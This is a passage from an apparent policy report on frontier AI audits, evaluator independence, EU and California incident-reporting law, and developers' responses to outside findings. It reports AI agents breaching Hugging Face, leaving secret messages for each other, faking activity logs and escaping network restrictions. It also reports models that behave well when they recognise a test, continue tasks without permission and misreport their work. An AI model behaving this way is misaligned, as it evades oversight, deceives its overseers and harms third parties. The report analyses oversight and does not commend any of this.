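Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluators do have the same basic conflict of interest, because they depend on developers for their next invitation or contract. This does not show that they falsify results, as Gujarat's auditors did. Smaller concessions are more likely, such as softening a phrase in a summary or choosing not to contest a redaction.

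Gujarat also had three of the safeguards that people now propose for AI audits: accreditation, a limit on repeat engagements and the threat of losing a licence. These safeguards did not keep auditors honest while factories chose and paid their own auditors. The finding is especially relevant to AI audit laws because Illinois has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest but lets the developer hire the auditor.

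Repeat tests could work well for models because a second team can run the same test on the same saved checkpoint, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. With only five developers, giving each audit a one-in-five chance of being rechecked would leave a 33% chance (0.8^5) of a year with no rechecks. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would be better, and is closer to what the researchers did in Gujarat.

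Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy in AI. Auditors in Gujarat measured listed pollutants against legal limits, so a second measurement could show whether the first was wrong. Much of an AI audit consists of judging whether a safeguard is adequate or a threshold sensible, and two honest experts may disagree. Paying only for results that someone can check would encourage auditors to spend their time on the easy questions.

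Even an honest auditor can also fail to find the truth. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure sulphur dioxide, and the reforms gave them an incentive to do it. An AI auditor with perfect incentives could still miss problems in a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Factories could similarly run cleaner equipment on the day of an audit, because they knew the date in advance. Changing who pays the auditor doesn't fix this, though unannounced checks help.

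Finally, the reports went to a regulator that could close a factory. Honest audits in AI would have less effect on behaviour if nobody could penalise a company for a bad result. Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft. These are small sums for most companies the law covers. The White House Accord has no penalties.

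### How AI developers choose and pay evaluators now

AI developers currently decide which evaluators to let in. The largest agreement so far is between Anthropic and Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment.

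The total is at least $400 million a year, several hundred times the estimated minimum price of one AAL-2 audit. Half of it is Accenture's own investment and all of it is meant to build capacity, so it is not simply a fee. But Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's work directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic justifies this by the urgency of the work and thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

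On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. Like the AI Evaluator Forum, they said that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer and that its payment should not depend on its findings. They also said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator.

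The condition on other business is awkward for Accenture, which helps businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025, it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. A harsh report can therefore put much more than the evaluation fee at risk, the same problem that Andersen's consulting work for Enron created. Accenture may well manage the conflict honestly, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had.

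METR takes no payment from developers and says it accepts no funding from their executives. The Straits Times reports that METR would pay for its own part in the embedded work. Critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors can also have interests, and the mapping of evaluation funders found that a few supply most of the money.

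### Pooled money, public money and assigned auditors

Proposals for reform often treat payment and choice as one problem. They are separate, and the Gujarat researchers changed both.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | All developers, by a set formula | Depends on who runs the fund | Developers may control the fund or leave it |
| Government funding | Taxpayers | Usually a public body | Budget cuts and political pressure |
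| Assignment by a regulator | Could be any of the above, or the developer | The regulator | Few auditors to assign |

A pooled fund weakens the link between a developer's money and its auditor's findings. But if the developers ran the fund together, they could favour auditors who were easy on all of them. A voluntary fund would lose money whenever a member left, and a company that had just received a bad report would have a reason to leave. A compulsory charge set by law would avoid that. Illinois already makes large developers pay fees, according to LegiScan, so a charge for audits would extend an existing practice. If five developers each paid $1.2 million a year, the fund could buy an AAL-2 audit of each at the lowest estimated price and have $1 million left for repeat tests.

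Government funding removes the auditor's commercial interest and suits work that produces no income, such as research into better audit methods. But it doesn't guarantee access. Public money gives Britain's AISI staff and computing power but no right to see a model. A government may also want its national companies to succeed, or may be a customer for their models. The auditor would then need protection from ministers as well as developers.

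Having a regulator assign auditors deals most directly with developers' search for a lenient one, since a strict auditor cannot lose a client by being strict. If fees were fixed, the developer could even pay the auditor without gaining much influence. But a regulator might find only three or four organisations able to audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Some of those few organisations would already have commercial ties to the developer. Sharing a few auditors also increases the risk that one company's secrets reach another, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

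As a compromise, a regulator could start by keeping a list of qualified auditors and assigning one from it, letting the developer object only on published grounds such as security or a conflict of interest. The developer could keep out an auditor who posed a real risk, but would have to explain rejecting a known critic. This would put into practice the aim of Brundage and colleagues, who want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also consider it urgent to study other ways of paying auditors.

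Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, according to The Straits Times. Assigning auditors at random would not help if they all shared the same methods and blind spots. Occasionally sending in a second team with no ties to the first would at least give readers two opinions to compare.

### Too few standards and too few auditors

Skadden reports that Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, which tell them how to gather evidence and when to withhold a clean opinion. There are no agreed standards in frontier AI for how much testing is enough or how reliable a monitor must be. Anthropic noted in September that there were also none for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

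The technology industry group TechNet opposed the Illinois audit rule. Its representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

TechNet's objection applies more to some questions than to others. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it reported, followed its release procedure and gave the board accurate information, as in the case of the 40 model versions. Answering those questions requires access and care more than a national standard. But an auditor's answer to whether the company's threshold for catastrophic risk is low enough would, at present, be largely a personal judgment. Early audits could be useful if auditors kept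 to the first kind of question and said so clearly.

Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because auditors learn what a standard should contain by doing audits. Under the White House Accord, the companies that will undergo the audits also develop the standards. They know the technology best, but they have a strong incentive to prefer requirements they already meet.

There is also a shortage of people to do the audits. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession described in the Illinois law does not exist. But Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, told CBS News that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits between them.

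Accounting firms know how to sample records, document evidence and resist a client's excuses, but few of their staff can tell whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Specialist evaluators can investigate the model but have little experience of giving formal opinions on a whole company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the opinion and hire specialists in areas such as security and biology.

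They also want accreditation for auditors and a non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created after Enron. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could also order repeat tests like those that made a difference in Gujarat, and would need the authority to see the same confidential evidence as the original auditor.

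Illinois lawmakers moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which left almost 18 months after the governor's signature to train people and agree on methods. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, according to Hunton, so the first auditors will have little history of compliance to examine.

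## Reports required by law, before release and after an incident

The European Union and California already require reports from developers of the most advanced models. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Some reports are due when a developer releases a model, some cover internal use, and some follow an incident. Officials get the fullest versions, and the public gets a summary or nothing.

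### What officials can know that the public cannot

Publishing incident reports would sometimes do harm, for example when a report on a break-in describes a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed yet. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts incident reports from public records requests. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

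Developers also have commercial secrets, such as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October report. A regulator with a duty of secrecy could read that evidence and check METR's judgment without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

But outside readers, who have caught problems in public reports, can't check confidential ones. METR found the miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's February risk report, and outside critics noticed that OpenAI had not explained its rating of o3. An agency needs its own specialists to catch such problems. According to Agence Europe, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU rules on advanced models, had 140 staff before its full powers took effect, and 40 of them worked on AI safety.

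As with confidential safety cases, outsiders struggle to judge the regulator's work. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the California committee that held a hearing on the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. She said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. If the committee's chair couldn't tell, ordinary voters probably couldn't either.

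*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) adds that a report may achieve little if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. After the Hugging Face breach, many of the most useful questions came from people outside government, including academics and employees of OpenAI's competitors. They could ask them because the companies had made the basic facts public.

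### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models, to assess and reduce those risks. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed.

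The *Code of Practice* (full text in an unofficial online edition by Zacherl, 2025) requires signatories to write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office before putting a model on the EU market. The report must include all test results relevant to the risks and explain how staff ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how its scores compare with human scores.

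The developer must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model cheats in 5% of runs, five samples have only a 23% chance of including an example of cheating, while 100 samples would have a chance of more than 99%. The AI Office can ask for a larger set, but five samples are enough to meet the requirement unless it does.

Several parts of the report resemble a safety case. The developer must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. A signatory that presented results like o3's would also have to explain to the AI Office why it considered them safe.

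In the report, developers also describe in general terms the techniques they plan to use on the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI models to develop it. They should also report changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as the model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read. System cards seldom cover a company's plans, which would be of great interest to competitors.

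The AI Office receives all this by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

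The public may see very little of this. Signatories publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

Signatories must have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days.

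Under the Code, evaluators should have enough time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, they should also get access to the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission, which helps keep private test questions out of training data.

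Apollo Research had three days with a near-final GPT-6 Astra and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, both much shorter than the 20 that the Code gives as an example. This doesn't establish that either developer broke the Code, since 20 is not a fixed minimum and other evaluators may have had longer. But evaluators now have to accept whatever time a developer offers, and they would be in a stronger position if the AI Office insisted on 20.

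The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. How the AI Office interprets "dependence" will largely determine which evaluators qualify. A large consultancy could earn a good deal from a developer without depending on the income, so it might qualify even though critics would see a conflict of interest.

Like a system card, the Model Report comes too late to warn anyone about early internal use. But the Act requires developers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so officials should at least know the model exists.

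### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold that Illinois later adopted for its audits. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, which also exceed the same $500 million revenue threshold.

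Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing before release, so a large developer could meet this last requirement by stating that no outside evaluators were involved.

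Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They can cover models that nobody outside the company has used, which is a clear advantage over a release report.

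The weakness of these reports is that they have to cover "any" assessment a large developer carries out, but the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments. The developer only has to publish a framework that describes how it assesses this risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only the assessments it carries out, it has an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously.

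Arnold and Llerena also find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of information about internal use, since the federal government may need it most. A clause in SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The clause does not mention the summaries about internal use, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

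Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. This resembles the policy Redwood Research proposed, but it doesn't require an outside reviewer to confirm that the redactions hide nothing important.

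SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A large developer could therefore face a penalty in California for misleading readers about such risk in a system card.

Employees who work on serious safety risks have some protection if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

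### How the two sets of rules compare

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary code; the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying Act since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Contents of the release report | Test results with samples, reasons why the risk is acceptable, safeguards and their limits, development plans | Uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of risk assessments and outside involvement |
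| Deadline | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | On or before release |
| Who reads it | The AI Office, unredacted; the public may get a summary | Anyone, with redactions |
| Internal use | Part of the Model Report, which is due only when the model goes on the market | Summary to Cal OES every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
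| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who reads incident reports | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Maximum penalty | Under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

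In Europe, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the maximum for each violation is the same for companies of any size, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, so any event that California's definition doesn't cover won't be covered in the other two states either.

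### When a system card is enough

In California, a developer can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a system card. This saves it from writing the same thing twice, but the law does little to raise the standard of cards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 goes far beyond the minimum, and a much less detailed one could also comply.

A system card can't replace incident reports or the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Large developers must also publish their safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

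In the EU, a developer can refer to documents that the AI Office already has, so parts of a system card may go into the Model Report. An ordinary card alone would not be enough, because developers usually leave out sensitive details that the AI Office is supposed to see. A card could more easily serve as the public summary, which needs only a high-level account of the risk assessment results and safeguards.

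### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents under the EU AI Act's *Article 91*, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines.

The Commission used it within weeks to request information from more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests were the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act and followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

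The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Mondaq's August round-up (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reported recipients. It describes questions about what stops models from taking unsanctioned actions and what the companies do when a model breaks out of containment.

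A request for information lets officials ask about matters that a developer left out of its own report. Sending one doesn't mean they have found that the company broke the rules. The public has seen neither the full questions nor the answers, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the new powers have produced anything a system card would not.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July breach and other incidents. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI does not deny that its models hacked Hugging Face, and it had already called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

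Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or oversight, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that the company misled the public about safety. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach.

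AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that OpenAI itself told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and the total does not show how serious most of them were.

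The state's two claims are under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but it might count violations quite differently. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful conduct, which could matter more to the company than the penalties.

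Through the case, the public also learned details that SB 53's incident reports are not designed to reveal. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and the figure of more than 80 appeared in the complaint a month later. Under SB 53, Cal OES will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, in an annual report starting in 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, Cal OES may have to keep that report vague to prevent readers from identifying them.

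Other officials have fewer ways to get answers. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and when

Incident reports cover events that a developer could not have described in a release document because they had not happened yet. The July breach involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model that had no system card. Even if OpenAI had been candid in Sol's card, it could only have warned that the model tended to cheat.

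| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| Early August | OpenAI staff give further details at a security conference |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official tells legislators that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold |
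| Late August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The 20 July date comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with OpenAI's own test. A reporting duty on developers would have achieved nothing during those days, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

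OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, faster than California's 15-day limit or the five days that the EU Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. But perhaps it should have known sooner. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a breakout that lasted for months before the attack, and according to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

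### Whether the law required a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt.

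The remaining category covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law's exclusion for tests is worded more narrowly than KQED reported when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena say the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They find it unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

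Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR's report described agents that had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the argument that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it does not settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. An agency that must decide before an investigation ends may easily decide on incomplete facts.

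Arnold and Llerena also point out that under this definition, a developer must work out whether a model was deceptive and what the incident implies about catastrophic risk before it knows whether it has to report. Often nobody can answer those questions until after the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

The EU Code is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, if the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to them. It applies throughout a model's life, so it also covers the model that was unreleased. The Hugging Face breach looks reportable under that wording, though the Code doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports.

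The EU reports should also be more informative than California's. Cal OES asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Under the Code, the first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, and the company's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

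### What METR and Redwood could investigate

Most of the independent detail about the breach came from an investigation that OpenAI allowed voluntarily. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and one Redwood Research researcher spent six days on site. The investigation was separate from their review of OpenAI's monitoring in the same weeks. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found the message board they used to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. SB 53's short form would have required far less detail.

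Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. These problems probably affect simple counts less than conclusions about what the attacking agents were trying to achieve.

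The terms also restricted what they could investigate. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to look into how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but not about whether OpenAI acted responsibly. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what the company knew, and when, was still an open question.

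A regulator with investigative powers could pursue that question without OpenAI's agreement. It would still need people able to analyse the large volume of records.

### Twelve weeks before the Medicare disclosure

California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The access to a Medicare portal happened on 18 June and was disclosed on 10 September, 84 days later.

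Legal deadlines might not have shortened this delay much, because they run only from when the developer learns of the incident. If OpenAI learned of the access in August, a report on 10 September would have missed the EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, and would have met a 15-day limit only if the discovery came on or after 26 August. The weeks between 18 June and the discovery would not have counted toward either limit. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

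SB 53 might not have required a report, since illegitimate access to data involves no death or injury. Neither SB 53's reporting rules nor the Code's require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agents entered. That organisation has the most urgent need to know, because it may have to close the security gap and warn the people whose data it holds. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations.

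Some incidents have become public in other ways. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Proposals for a wider duty

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. To limit the burden of reporting, a company could send a brief notice at first and the details after it has dealt with the incident. They want agencies to be able to revise the list of reportable events, since some kinds will become familiar and new ones will appear.

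OpenAI has also publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a month after learning of the breach, according to Fortune (2026). The company had opposed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual outside audits and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the breach, though that can't be tested.

Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A regulator needs some limit on what must be reported. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, it would receive 400 reports, slightly more than one a day. Staff could read that many short notices but investigate only a few of the incidents, so they would need a quick way to pick out the serious ones.

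## Whether outside findings change what developers do

Most outside evaluators can't make a developer act on what they find. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations are supposed to help developers find and fix a model's faults, then test it again before they decide whether to release it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often an outside finding leads to a fix that the public can see.

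### What the study counted

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

The researchers classed a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. A company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own framework recognises. But those frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, so a finding about bias would probably not qualify. The findings they excluded at this stage were not necessarily reassuring.

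| Step | Findings | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings in 449 reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 18.8% |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 84.8% |
| Of these, no specific and proportionate response on public record | 154 | 86.0% |

The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance. They then checked whether each of the 179 findings had received a "specific and proportionate" response. A response counted if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 findings had such a response.

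Governments did not do much more. The researchers found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### How much the 86% can prove

The study counts a company that fixes a fault without announcing it as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 unanswered findings, 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, would have led to a fix, and the study would still have reported 86% without a response. Some of this silence would be reasonable, since a detailed account of a repaired safeguard may help future attackers.

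A public fix doesn't count either if the company doesn't credit the outsider. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a passage from OpenAI's November system card saying that the company changed how the models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The passage doesn't specify whether OpenAI's staff or an outside tester observed the regressions. These models came out too late for the study, but a researcher who found that sentence in an earlier card would have had to record no response.

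Only a mitigation counts as a response, so a well-argued refusal also counts as no response. Developers sometimes have grounds to refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative much beyond the specific settings of a test.

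The researchers also had to judge which hazards were credible and which responses were proportionate. The same November card shows how hard that can be. According to thezvi's reading, OpenAI's own tests showed very little progress in the new Astra's biological abilities, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI kept the model at its "High" level for biology and wrote that it was beginning to prepare for "Critical", the next level up. It may have done so because of Sequitur's findings, or it might have done so anyway.

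Modest disagreements of this kind would not overturn the result. If a second team accepted 20 more responses, the share of findings without a response would fall from 86% to 75%. A looser rule on attribution could lower it much further. The 179 findings also don't each represent a separate decision, because one report may contain several findings about the same model, and a single fix may address all of them.

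The sample includes only findings that evaluators published. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI's outside testers could publish freely about tests they ran on a released model, but needed approval to publish what they had found before release. The figure could therefore overstate how responsive developers are if they blocked embarrassing findings about faults they had not fixed, or understate it if they fixed faults before release and left evaluators with little to publish. Developers also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared.

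Casper co-authored the proposals for embedded assessments and frontier audits, so he has a view on these questions. But the result is awkward for advocates of outside evaluation as well as for developers.

The study is good evidence that when an outsider reports a significant hazard, readers can seldom find out from the company what it did in response. A regulator or customer who relies on published documents therefore can't tell whether the hazard remains. The study doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings, or that 86% of the hazards remain.

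The figure also doesn't measure the whole value of outside evaluation. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI describes these evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Confirming such a claim is useful even if the developer changes nothing. To learn whether outside testing makes models safer, researchers would have to compare similar models that did and didn't undergo it.

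*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects to making outsiders prove that a model is dangerous, and the result strengthens that objection. In most of the cases Casper and his co-authors examined, an outsider had reported a significant hazard and the public saw no specific response.

### Fixes that followed an outside finding

Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses that METR found in its agent monitoring in March 2026. METR announced the fixes, so on a strict reading of the study's definition, they would count only if Anthropic had also documented them and credited METR. METR has not reported retesting them. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators had only OpenAI's own account of its repairs.

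METR checked one correction, writing a second review to cover the changes Anthropic made after METR criticised its February risk report. But those changes were to a document, which outsiders can check more easily than a monitoring system.

OpenAI made far larger changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Path to Astra* describes OpenAI pausing certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring, and tightened its alignment training and thresholds. The company then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI was responding to a real attack rather than to an evaluator's finding, and METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine the repairs.

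Verification of OpenAI's improved controls might have been useful. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI restarted its large paused run, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Either the improved controls still had a gap or they did not cover that run. OpenAI then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

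### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's most visible decision to withhold a model followed its own tests. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The model continued tasks without permission, misreported its work, and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not name the evaluations.

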